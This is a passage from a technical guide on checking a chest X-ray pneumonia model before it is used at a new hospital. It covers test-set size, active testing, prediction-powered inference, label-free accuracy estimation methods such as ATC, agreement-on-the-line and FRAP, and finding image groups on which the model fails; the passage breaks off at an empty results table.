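Several images of one patient are not independent, because a model that misreads one is more likely to misread the next. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

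D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between the model's being right on one image and on another of the same patient. With five images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, D is 3. The 865 images then carry as much information as 865/3, or about 288, independent ones, and the interval grows to about 3.5 points. Restoring the 2-point interval would take about 2,595 images from 519 patients, or one image from each of 865 patients. The hospital avoids the problem by labelling one X-ray per patient, the first from a randomly chosen visit.

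Its criteria need more images than this. Sensitivity depends only on X-rays with pneumonia, and estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within ±2 points requires 865 of them. With pneumonia in 30% of the X-rays, the staff have to label about 2,884. The roughly 2,019 without pneumonia are enough to estimate a specificity of 85% to within ±1.6 points. If a fifth of the pneumonia X-rays come from portable machines, that slice has only 173, and a sensitivity of 85% there would have an interval of ±5.3 points. If two radiologists each spend one minute on every X-ray, the labelling takes about 96 hours of their time in total.

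A small test set can still show large differences between methods. *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification* (2026) tested how well models told leukaemia cells from healthy ones on an entire dataset of 260 images kept out of training. One encoder reached 63% accuracy with a linear probe and 91% with LoRA, a gap far too large for chance to explain. With another encoder, DinoBloom, the best result was 94.2%, from a linear probe that also used similar labelled images. LoRA alone reached 93.1%, a difference of only three images, which chance could explain.

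The normal-approximation formula for a confidence interval fails when accuracy is near 100%. If a model makes no errors on 100 images, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although the true error rate could still be 3%. When a model makes no errors on n images, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n.

Measures such as macro-F1 have no simple formula for a confidence interval, so researchers often estimate one with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, recompute the measure, and repeat this thousands of times. Sharma and Tapadiva drew 4,000 such samples from 3,816 MLL23 images and scored each pair of encoders on the same samples, which removes the variation that affects both. RedDino's lead over DinoBloom-L was 0.151, with an interval from 0.134 to 0.168. If predictions for cells from the same patient tend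 to be right or wrong together, the true interval is wider. Resampling patients instead of images would account for this, but it requires patient identifiers.

### Active testing

With random sampling, most labels go to images that the model gets right. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) proposed labelling the images likely to be most informative about a fixed model's performance, then correcting for the bias this selection introduces.

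Suppose the hospital has N unlabelled X-rays and can afford M labels. A second model, the surrogate, estimates how likely the first model is to be wrong on each X-ray. The method draws X-rays at random, but gives those with a higher expected error a higher chance. If ℓ is 1 when the model is wrong about the mth X-ray drawn and 0 when it is right, the estimated error rate is the average of Vℓ over the M draws, with the weight

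V = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)Q) − 1).

Q is the probability that the method would choose that X-ray from those still unlabelled. If all the remaining X-rays are equally likely to be chosen at every draw, each weight V is 1 and the result is the ordinary average. With 10,000 X-rays and 500 labels, the first X-ray drawn gets a weight of about 0.29 if it was four times as likely to be chosen as the average X-ray, and 1.95 if it was half as likely. The weights make the estimate right on average for any surrogate, as long as every unlabelled X-ray has some chance of being chosen.

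A poor surrogate can still make the estimate more variable than random sampling would, which is a risk for a hospital that cannot test its surrogate in advance. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) used 500 labels to estimate the loss of a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings. They did this on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, two collections of everyday images. Over 1,000 repetitions on each, random sampling came closer to the true value than standard active testing did. They suggest that the surrogate tracked the real losses poorly, so errors sometimes turned up on images with large weights.

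Active testing also selects images for labelling based on one model. The second hospital can reuse a random sample to compare later models on equal terms. A sample concentrated on one model's likely errors can still be used with its sampling weights, but may give a noisy estimate for the next model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a version of active testing for tasks other than classification, such as outlining or locating objects in images.

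### Choosing between several models

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents CODA, a method for choosing which images to label when the goal is to find the best of several models on the target data. CODA first runs every model on every unlabelled image and adds up the predictions to form a provisional consensus label for each image. It compares each model's predictions with these labels to get an initial estimate of how often the model confuses each class with each other class. CODA then requests the label expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, updates its estimates, and repeats. Few labels go to images on which all the models agree, because these usually reveal little about which model is better.

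CODA beat five other methods, including random sampling, on 18 of 26 image and text tasks. More than half the time, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best.

CODA has done poorly on tasks that share features with the hospital's pneumonia detection, which is a yes-or-no medical task with unequal classes. On Camelyon17, a yes-or-no task of finding tumours in lymph node tissue, it chose worse models over the first 100 labels than random sampling did. Its two worst results were on text tasks where one class was much more common than the other and some candidate models heavily favoured the common class. CODA also picks the model with the highest accuracy, while the hospital cares about sensitivity and specificity separately. Even when CODA picks the right model, the hospital still has to measure whether that model is good enough.

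### Prediction-powered inference

Predictions on the unlabelled images can also reduce the number of labels needed. "Prediction-powered inference" (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses a small labelled sample to correct the predictions' average error. The correction is valid regardless of how the predictions were made.

For the accuracy of a classifier, let y be 1 if the classifier is right about an image and 0 if it is wrong. Let f be a prediction of y, which might be the classifier's own confidence or the output of a second model. With n labelled and N unlabelled images, the estimate is

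(average y on the n labelled images) + (average f on the N unlabelled images) − (average f on the n labelled images).

Suppose a classifier's predicted correctness averages 85% on 10,000 unlabelled X-rays. On 300 labelled ones it averages 84%, but the classifier is right on only 78% of them, so the predictions are 6 points too high. Subtracting those 6 points from 85% gives an estimated accuracy of 79%. Without the labels, the estimate would have been 85%.

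The gain depends on how well f separates the images the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of labels saved is about R², the proportion of the variation in y that f explains. An R² of one half is hard to reach when y is whether the classifier is right, and even a fairly good f may bring only a modest gain. Suppose f correctly sorts the X-rays into an easy half, where the classifier is right 98% of the time, and a hard half, where it is right 60% of the time. The overall accuracy is 79%, and R² is 0.19²/(0.79 × 0.21), or about 0.22. The 300 labels then give the same precision as about 380 would without f, and the interval shrinks from about ±4.6 points to ±4.1.

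If f is poor, the original method can give a wider interval than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) introduces a version that multiplies the difference between the two averages of f by a factor λ, estimated from the data, so that poor predictions count for less. Mani, Xu and colleagues showed in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that the resulting intervals "always improve" on those from the labels alone, as the *PPI++* abstract claims, only when there are many labels, because estimating λ from a few adds error. One remedy is to estimate λ on half the labels, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. For normally distributed data, this improves on the labels alone only if the correlation between f and y exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.08 with 300. Correctness is not normally distributed, but Mani and colleagues suggest the formula as a rule of thumb.

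One can also combine the two approaches by choosing the X-rays on which the predictions are most likely to be wrong. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using a larger CLIP model's zero-shot answers as the predictions. The combination was more accurate than random sampling in every setting except one on Tiny-ImageNet, where it did about equally well. These results come from the team that proposed the method, and the tests used everyday images, on which zero-shot CLIP is strong. Its answers on chest X-rays could be much less informative.

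### When neither method helps

The hospital still has to label some of its own X-rays to use active testing or prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same distribution. If the staff combined the first hospital's labels with their own unlabelled X-rays, they would be correcting the predictions using an error measured on the first hospital's X-rays. A similar problem arises if they label only the X-rays that are easiest to retrieve.

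Both methods also treat each label as the truth, so they don't correct label errors. The usual formulas assume independent images, which is a problem when there are several images per patient, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* leaves the extension to grouped data as future work.

Both methods are simplest to use for overall accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of all X-rays that both show pneumonia and are flagged, divided by the share that show pneumonia, so the staff would have to estimate both shares and allow for the uncertainty in each. They would also need to repeat this for each slice, and a predictor that works well overall may be least reliable on the portable X-rays, where labels are scarcest. If the hospital can spare the 96 hours of reading, a plain random sample is easier to analyse and also works for every later model.

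## Estimating accuracy on target data without labels

Labelling a large enough test set takes radiologists a lot of time, while unlabelled X-rays cost the second hospital almost nothing. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy using only the first hospital's labelled X-rays and the second hospital's unlabelled ones. Their estimates are sometimes within a few percentage points of the true accuracy, but they all depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check without labels from the second hospital.

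### Why no method works in general

Suppose the model flags 349 of 1,000 X-rays at the second hospital. If 300 of the patients have pneumonia, and the model flags 279 of them and 70 of the others, its accuracy is 90.9%. But perhaps only 100 of the patients have pneumonia, because a haze that meant fluid at the first hospital is often just underexposure on the second hospital's machines. If the model flags 93 of these patients and 256 of the others, its accuracy is 73.7%.

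The X-rays, the model's outputs and the first hospital's data are the same in both worlds. Only the labels at the second hospital differ. An estimation method without access to those labels has the same inputs in both worlds, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 8.6 points in at least one of them. Collecting more unlabelled X-rays does not help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

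An estimate therefore requires an assumption about how the two hospitals' data are related. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same at both hospitals, so one can reweight the source images to match the target. If X-rays with pacemakers make up 2% of the source data and 10% of the target data, each one in the source data gets a weight of five. Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of target image appears in the source data. If the first hospital has no X-rays with pacemakers, its labels cannot be used to estimate the model's accuracy on them.

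Under label shift, P(x|y) stays the same, so the model keeps its 93% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The share of X-rays it flags then reveals the share π that show pneumonia:

0.349 = 0.93π + 0.10(1 − π), so π = 0.30.

This gives an accuracy of 90.9%, which is correct in the first world. In the second world, the label-shift assumption is false because specificity has fallen to about 72%. But the model still flags 34.9% of the X-rays, so the calculation still gives 90.9%.

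Most recent methods instead assume something about how models behave, for instance that a model's confidence falls when it makes more errors, or that models disagree more when they are less accurate.

### How confidence changes under a shift

A classifier's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to the class it chose. The classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers given with that confidence are correct. If a model were calibrated on the target data, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, so its accuracy could be measured without labels. But a calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. If 30% of the X-rays at the second hospital showed pneumonia, a model that gave every X-ray there a 30% chance of pneumonia would be calibrated, but it could not tell sick patients from healthy ones.

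The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the images into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of images in bin b and N is the total number.

The blood-cell audit showed that a probe can be well calibrated on one laboratory's images and badly overconfident on another's. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how this overconfidence develops as image quality falls. They trained linear probes on 16 frozen encoders, using four datasets of satellite and aerial images. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The probes averaged 84% accuracy on the unaltered images.

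| Change to the images | Mean accuracy at severity 3 | Mean accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

Accuracy fell faster than confidence, so almost every model became overconfident. Under severity-3 cloud, average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.034 to 0.40 for the eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.038 to 0.24 for the seven pretrained on everyday photographs. The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy cannot exceed its ECE, so the average gap for the satellite and aerial encoders could be as large as 40 points.

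The specialised encoders did worse even though the two groups were equally accurate and equally well calibrated on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues found that the specialised encoders' embeddings changed less when the images were degraded, although they lost just as much useful information. The probe may have kept giving confident answers because its input still resembled the embeddings of clean images. This is only a correlation, and one specialised encoder, Panopticon, had stable embeddings but was the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differ in architecture and size, so the type of pretraining data may not be the cause.

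The standard remedies did little. After temperature scaling on 400 clean images per dataset, the specialised encoders' average ECE under severity-3 cloud was still 0.40. Replacing the linear probe with a Gaussian process, a classifier that also represents uncertainty about the function it has learned, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. The team also tested referring the 10% of answers with the lowest model confidence to a person. This raised the accuracy of the remaining answers on clean images, but the benefit disappeared under severe corruption because model confidence was high for many of the wrong answers.

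These changes were artificial, and the worst hid much of the evidence. At severity 5, cloud covered the entire image. A new X-ray machine would probably have a smaller effect. The team also did not fine-tune the encoders, so the results may not apply to the pneumonia model, which its developers adapted with LoRA.

### Average thresholded confidence

A method can use confidence without assuming that it equals accuracy. Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence, or ATC, in 2022. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

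1. Measure the model's error on labelled source images that it did not train on. Suppose this is 10%.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which exactly 10% of those images fall.
3. Count the share of target images below the same threshold. If it is 23%, the estimated error is 23% and the estimated accuracy is 77%.

ATC can work for a miscalibrated model, because if all the model's confidences are too high, the threshold is higher too. For a yes-or-no task such as detecting pneumonia, temperature scaling has no effect on the estimate, because it doesn't change how the images rank by confidence.

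ATC's estimate is accurate when the number of correct answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it. ATC chooses the threshold so that this holds on the source images, but it can stop holding after a shift. If the model starts making confident mistakes, ATC counts them as correct because they fall above the threshold.

How well ATC tracks accuracy depends on the model. Deng and colleagues computed ATC and the true accuracy of five models on 95 corrupted versions of the ImageNet test set. ATC explained 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.977) for a vision transformer, but only 41% for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. A high R² means that ATC rises and falls with accuracy, but its estimates can still be wrong. An estimate that was always 10 points too high would have an R² of 1.

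The second hospital would still not know whether the model meets its criteria for sensitivity and specificity, because label-free methods that estimate overall accuracy don't separate false alarms from missed cases. If 300 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, an accuracy of 77% means 230 errors. Sensitivity would be 100% and specificity 67% if all of these were false alarms, but sensitivity would be only 23% and specificity 100% if all were missed cases.

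### Accuracy-on-the-line and agreement-on-the-line

Another approach compares several models. In 2021, Miller and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on source data against their accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy-on-the-line. The relationship is closer to linear on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

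If the line has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.4, a model with 90% accuracy on the source data, which is 1.28 on the probit scale, has a target value of 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.4, or about 0.75. This converts back to an accuracy of 77%. But fitting the line this way requires target labels, because it uses several models' accuracy on the target data.

In 2022, Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate this line without labels from the target data. Two models agree on an image if they give it the same answer, so measuring how often they agree requires no labels. Agreement rates between pairs of models followed a line only when accuracies did, and the two lines then had nearly the same slope and intercept. They called this pattern agreement-on-the-line. In the pneumonia example, a pair of models that agreed on 92% of the first hospital's X-rays would agree on about 81% of the second's.

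*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) gives two ways to turn this into an estimate. ALine-S fits a line to the agreement rates and applies it to each model's source accuracy. ALine-D uses only the slope, a, from that line. For each pair of models i and j, it writes the equation

½(Tᵢ + Tⱼ) = G_target + a(½(Sᵢ + Sⱼ) − G_source),

where S and T are a model's source and target accuracy and G is the pair's agreement rate, all on the probit scale. Everything except the two T values is known. Three models give three equations with three unknowns, and with more models the method finds the values that fit all the equations best.

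#### Making it work for foundation models

Baek and colleagues used networks trained from scratch, which end up quite different from one another. Copies adapted from one foundation model share most or all of their weights, so they may agree with each other even when they are wrong. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* tested three ways of making the copies more varied, using linear probes trained on a frozen CLIP encoder. The probes differed in either their random starting weights, the order of the training images, or which 10% of the training images they received. They were also trained for different lengths of time to get a range of accuracies.

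Only random starting weights made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the probes' agreement fell much less on the new images than their accuracy did. Across corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, ALine-D's average error was 15% with random starting weights, 37% with a random order and 36% with random subsets. These errors are relative to the true accuracy, so an error of 15% on a true accuracy of 60% is 9 percentage points. Random starting weights still worked best when the whole CLIP model was fine-tuned, but the average error was 29%.

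Training of the probes must also stop before it converges. A regularised linear probe has a single best solution, so training to convergence would produce the same probe from every starting point. The second hospital couldn't use this method if it had only the finished pneumonia model. The first hospital's developers would have to repeat the adaptation at least twice, starting with new random weights in the final layer each time, and share all the copies.

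#### When the line fails

Accuracy-on-the-line is an observed regularity that fails for some shifts. The fit of the agreement line can be computed without labels, so the 2024 paper used it as a warning and treated the estimates as reliable only when R² was above 0.95. The table compares ALine-S with ATC on some of the shifts tested, using linear probes on CLIP. Errors are again relative to the true accuracy.

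| New test images | R² of the agreement line | ALine-S error | ATC error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set) | Above 0.95 | 2% | 3% |
| ImageNetV2 (rebuilt ImageNet test set) | Above 0.95 | 8% | 3% |
| FMoW (satellite images from other times and places) | Above 0.95 | 7% | 12% |
| OfficeHome (product photographs) | Above 0.95 | 12% | 84% |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new locations) | 0.85 | 25% | 37% |
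| ImageNet with glass blur | 0.87 | 72% | 16% |
| Camelyon17 (lymph node tissue from another hospital) | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |

Following the warning would have avoided the worst ALine-S error in the table, which was on blurred ImageNet images. ATC was usually better on the shifts that failed the check, though not on the wildlife photographs. Camelyon17, the example closest to the pneumonia case, has the weakest linear fit. The small errors on that dataset are not evidence that agreement works there, because using average confidence as the accuracy estimate gave an error of only 9%.

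One reason for failure is that different vision encoders can follow different lines. For example, probes on CLIP keep more of their accuracy on shifted images than probes on some other encoders with the same source accuracy. If all the models were on one rising line, their accuracy rankings would be the same on source and target data. Lehmann and colleagues compared the two rankings for their 16 encoders using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.39 for severity-3 cloud but only 0.05 for severity-3 noise. With 16 encoders these values are imprecise, and accuracy under noise was so low that chance may have determined part of the ranking. Still, the results give little reason to expect one line for a mixed group of encoders.

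Underspecification can also break the linear relationship between source and target accuracy. A line predicts the same target accuracy for models with equal source accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 that had equal source accuracy but different accuracy on pixelated images, so no line could have predicted which copies would do better.

### How a shared shortcut misleads both methods

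The hospital's greatest worry is a model that relies confidently on the wrong cue. Suppose that the first hospital puts a small marker on some X-rays, and that every marked X-ray in the adaptation data shows pneumonia. The model learns to flag anything with the marker. The second hospital uses the same marker for a different purpose, on 20% of its X-rays, and only 30% of those show pneumonia. On the unmarked X-rays, the model is right 90% of the time. Its true accuracy is

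0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

For ATC, suppose that 10% of the unmarked X-rays fall below the confidence threshold. None of the marked ones do, because the model's confidence is high for all of them. Then 0.8 × 10% = 8% of all the X-rays fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 92%.

Agreement-on-the-line produces almost exactly the same error. If every copy of the model learned to use the marker, they all agree on all the marked X-rays. If a pair agrees on a share g of the source X-rays and of the unmarked target X-rays, it agrees on 0.8g + 0.2 of the target X-rays overall. A line fitted to such pairs predicts a target accuracy of about 92% from a source accuracy of 90%. The agreement rates fit a line very well, so the R² check does not detect the error.

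An estimate of 92% would be correct if every marked X-ray at the second hospital showed pneumonia. The two methods would give the same estimate in that case as they do in the real one, as the impossibility argument predicts. Agreement would be more accurate if some copies ignored the marker, because they would disagree with the others about the marked X-rays and lower the estimate. But if the marker is the easiest way to predict the labels, all the copies may well learn to use it.

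### Using another foundation model as a reference

A model that never trained on the first hospital's X-rays has had no chance to learn that hospital's marker. This is one reason to compare the adapted model with an outside reference. FRAP (Fused Reference Alignment Prediction) does this with a zero-shot classifier, for which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, used CLIP or SigLIP. It has four steps:

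1. The reference model compares each target image with a description of each class. Its raw similarities give nearly equal probabilities to every class, so FRAP applies temperature scaling. It chooses the temperature that brings the reference's probabilities as close as possible to the adapted model's on the unlabelled target images.
2. FRAP averages the two models' probabilities for each image, with weights proportional to their confidence.
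3. It scores each image by multiplying the adapted model's probability for each class by the averaged probability for that class, and adding up the results.
4. As in ATC, it finds the score below which the share of labelled source images equals the source error. The share of target images below that score is the estimated error.

Suppose the adapted model gives an X-ray a 90% chance of pneumonia and the reference gives it 60%. Their confidences are 0.9 and 0.6, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the weighted average is 78%. The score is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.22, or about 0.72. If the reference instead gives a 20% chance, the weighted average is 57% and the score falls to 0.56. Disagreement therefore makes FRAP more likely to count the adapted model's answer as an error, even though that model's confidence has not changed.

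Li and colleagues compared FRAP with nine other methods on 18 groups of test sets. The table below shows some of the results as the average absolute difference between estimated and true error, in percentage points. COTT, the strongest of the other methods, compares the model's predictions with the expected mix of classes and then applies a threshold. The last row is calculated from the published results.

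| Test group | FRAP with CLIP | COTT | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) to other digits | 12.4 | 13.8 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, new test images | 2.1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test set | 4.0 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 3.4 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Average of all 18 groups | 6.5 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 12.3 |
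| Average of the 14 groups without CIFAR | 6.9 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 |

FRAP has the lowest average error, at 6.53 points, but COTT is close behind at 6.72. Each method is best on six of the 18 groups. Four of FRAP's six wins are on the CIFAR groups. Without those groups, COTT is clearly better than FRAP, and ATC is slightly better. On digits, FRAP's estimates were off by 12.42 points, while plain average confidence was off by only 1.97.

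ATC's error of 12.7 points on CIFAR-100 is odd, because that group is the ordinary test set, with no deliberate shift. ATC sets its threshold so that the estimate is right on data of the same kind, so it should be nearly exact there. The error suggests that the images used to set the threshold were easier for the models than the test images, perhaps because the models had trained on some of them. If so, part of FRAP's advantage on CIFAR may come from being less affected by a badly set threshold.

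Other tests in the same work raise doubts about how much the reference contributes. Replacing CLIP with a reference that gave random answers raised the average error only from 6.53 to 8.10 points, which is still lower than ATC's. Choosing the temperature separately for each test set, rather than fixing it, barely helped CLIP and raised SigLIP's average error from 5.65 to 7.32 points. However, combining the two models does help, since treating the reference's answers as the true labels gave larger errors of 10.32 points with CLIP and 9.21 with SigLIP.

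The team estimated accuracy only for fairly small convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, and did not test adapted foundation models or medical images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that FRAP depends on how well the reference model performs on the images, and zero-shot CLIP has done poorly on specialised medical tasks. In the marker example, a reference model that could interpret X-rays accurately would disagree with the classifier on many of the marked ones, bringing the estimate down towards 78%. A reference model that was guessing would disagree with correct and incorrect flags alike. If the hospital can obtain even a few hundred labels, it could use FRAP's scores as the predictions in prediction-powered inference, which would correct their average error.

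### Confidence and dispersity

A model in unfamiliar conditions may start to predict the same class for nearly every image. Its confidence can stay high even then, so it helps to look at all its predictions together. Deng and colleagues call the spread of a model's predictions across the classes dispersity, and argue that accurate models tend to have both high confidence and high dispersity.

Their preferred measure combines the two. They put the model's probabilities into a matrix P, with a row for each of N images and a column for each of K classes. The nuclear norm of P is the sum of its singular values, which describe how much the rows vary in different directions. They divide it by its largest possible value:

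score = ‖P‖∗ / √(min(N, K) × N).

For two classes, a model that is certain about every image and chooses each class half the time scores 1. A model that is certain but always chooses the same class scores 0.71, and one that gives every image a 50% chance of each class scores 0.5.

To turn the score into an estimate of accuracy, developers compute it on several labelled datasets, such as corrupted copies of the source images, and fit a line relating score to accuracy. They can then use the line to estimate accuracy on a new unlabelled dataset. Across Deng and colleagues' four sets of tests, the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.98 with true accuracy, compared with 0.89 for ATC and 0.86 for average confidence. On ImageNet, datasets of newly collected photographs also lay close to a line fitted on artificially corrupted images.

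The score is higher when classes are evenly mixed, which makes it less suitable for rare diseases. A perfect and fully confident pneumonia model would score 0.98 where 30% of X-rays show pneumonia, but 0.89 where 10% do. Accuracy estimates from a line fitted at the first hospital would therefore partly reflect the change in prevalence. In their ImageNet tests, Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. That ratio is about 0.43 at the second hospital and 0.11 at the first. Average confidence was much less sensitive to class imbalance.

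### Ranking models without labels

If the second hospital has several models to choose from, it may only want to know which is best, not how accurate each one is. Estimates that are 15 points too high for every model still rank the models correctly, but errors of only 2 points can reverse the order of two close models if one estimate is too high and the other too low.

Deng and colleagues tested how well each score ranks large groups of models, including 180 trained on ImageNet and 90 zero-shot models. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each score and the true accuracy, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Results for Camelyon17, which had 45 candidate models, are also included in the average for the three real-world shifts. The other two are wildlife photographs and images in different artistic styles.

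| Score | ImageNet shifts | CIFAR-10 shifts | Three real-world shifts | Camelyon17 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| ATC | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Dispersity alone (entropy of the average prediction) | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

ATC ranked the ImageNet models very well but was almost useless for ranking models on Camelyon17. In the tests with CLIP probes, its accuracy estimates on Camelyon17 had an average error of only 6%. Those tests used different models, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show how a method can estimate accuracy adequately and still rank models poorly. ATC sets a separate threshold for each model on the source data, so a model that becomes more overconfident than the others on the target data will move up the ranking for that reason alone.

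The nuclear norm did much better on Camelyon17. Because all the candidates are scored on the same X-rays, differences in prevalence cannot affect the comparison, but the norm's bias towards an even mix of classes still can. At the second hospital, where 30% of X-rays show pneumonia, a confident model that flagged half of them would score 1, while a perfect model would score 0.98. Staff should therefore compare how often each candidate flags an X-ray before trusting the ranking.

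The models in these tests also differed widely, as many had different architectures. A hospital choosing between three versions of one adapted model would be comparing much more similar models, and a correlation of 0.77 across 45 varied models gives little assurance that the nuclear norm would rank them correctly. The hospital could use the nuclear norm to decide which of many models to examine first, then choose among the leading candidates using the X-rays it has labelled for tuning.

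## Finding groups of images on which the model fails

A model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays may learn to look for the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show how an average can hide poor performance on a group of images. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, and the model catches 76 of them but only 10 of the 20 without one. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, but its sensitivity is only 50% for the untreated patients, who would benefit most from a warning.

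The second hospital can decide in advance which groups of images to check, or use an algorithm to search for images on which the model often makes errors.

### Slices named in advance

The simplest slices come from metadata, the facts stored with each image. A hospital stores facts such as the machine, the patient's age and the direction of the X-ray beam, while a factory might store the camera and the lighting. The staff compute the model's sensitivity and specificity for each slice and compare them with the minimums they set.

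Many slices are small, and the usual formula for a confidence interval works badly on them. The Wilson interval is more reliable. It contains every true accuracy p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed accuracy p̂, where the standard error depends on p instead of p̂. With z = 1.96 and n images, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If the model flags 45 of 50 pneumonia X-rays from portable machines, it is right on 90% of them, but the confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the hospital can't tell whether the model meets the 85% minimum for that slice. If it flags all 50, the interval is 93% to 100%. Combining properties shrinks slices quickly. The hospital's test set has about 173 pneumonia X-rays from portable machines, and if a quarter of them are from patients over 75, that slice has only about 43.

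In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays with unusually rich metadata. The table shows some of their slices.

| Slice | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 87% | 47% | 94% |
| White patients | 87% | 43% | 94% |
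| Black patients | 83% | 60% | 89% |
| Beam from back to front | 89% | 59% | 93% |
| Beam from front to back | 87% | 46% | 94% |
| Patients with a collapsed lung | 95% | 39% | 100% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here. The model's specificity is much higher than its sensitivity, so its accuracy tends to be lower in any group where the disease is more common. It was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients, yet it detected a larger share of their enlarged hearts. Among the groups in the table, accuracy was highest and sensitivity lowest for patients with a collapsed lung, although the interval for that sensitivity is plus or minus 25 points.

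The difference between beam directions arises because a beam from the front magnifies the heart's outline. But metadata only help with recorded properties, so the hospital couldn't learn from any database field that the model fails on X-rays without a metal token.

### How slice discovery works

Slice discovery methods search for groups with many errors without being given the groups. The full procedure has five steps:

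1. An encoder computes an embedding for each labelled image.
2. A clustering algorithm groups images that look alike and on which the model makes the same kind of error.
3. A person or a language model describes each group in words.
4. The staff collect new images that fit the description.
5. They test the model on the new images.

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced, covers the first three steps. It uses an encoder trained on images and text, and models the data as a mixture of slices. For an image with embedding z, true label y and prediction ŷ, it computes the likelihood

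Σⱼ P(j) P(z|j) P(y|j)^γ P(ŷ|j)^γ,

where P(j) is the share of images in slice j. Domino chooses the slices that make the observed data most likely. If γ is 0, only appearance matters. A larger γ favours groups with the same kind of error, such as missed pneumonias, even if the images look less alike.

To describe a slice, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class from the average embedding of the slice. It then chooses the phrase whose text embedding best matches the difference. The hospital would need an encoder that connects X-rays with medical language, such as the one Eyuboglu and colleagues trained on X-rays and their reports.

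Domino was tested on 1,235 tasks with known failures. Some slices were rare in training, some had many wrong labels, and in others a misleading cue was correlated with the label. The measure was precision-at-10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered slice that belong to the known one. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday images with misleading cues, however, it did worse than sorting the images by true label and prediction. The hospital should therefore start by looking through the missed pneumonias and the false alarms separately, which takes almost no effort.

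*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) added the last two steps with a tool called AdaVision. A user types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching photographs from a collection of five billion. The user marks where the model fails, and the next search retrieves images similar to those failures. A language model generates further descriptions to try.

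Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision's descriptions with Domino's by collecting 50 new photographs for each coherent description. The table gives the average failure rate of two image classifiers, the strong ViT-H/14 and the older ResNet-50. Domino's range covers the results from two ways of writing captions.

| Source of the images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
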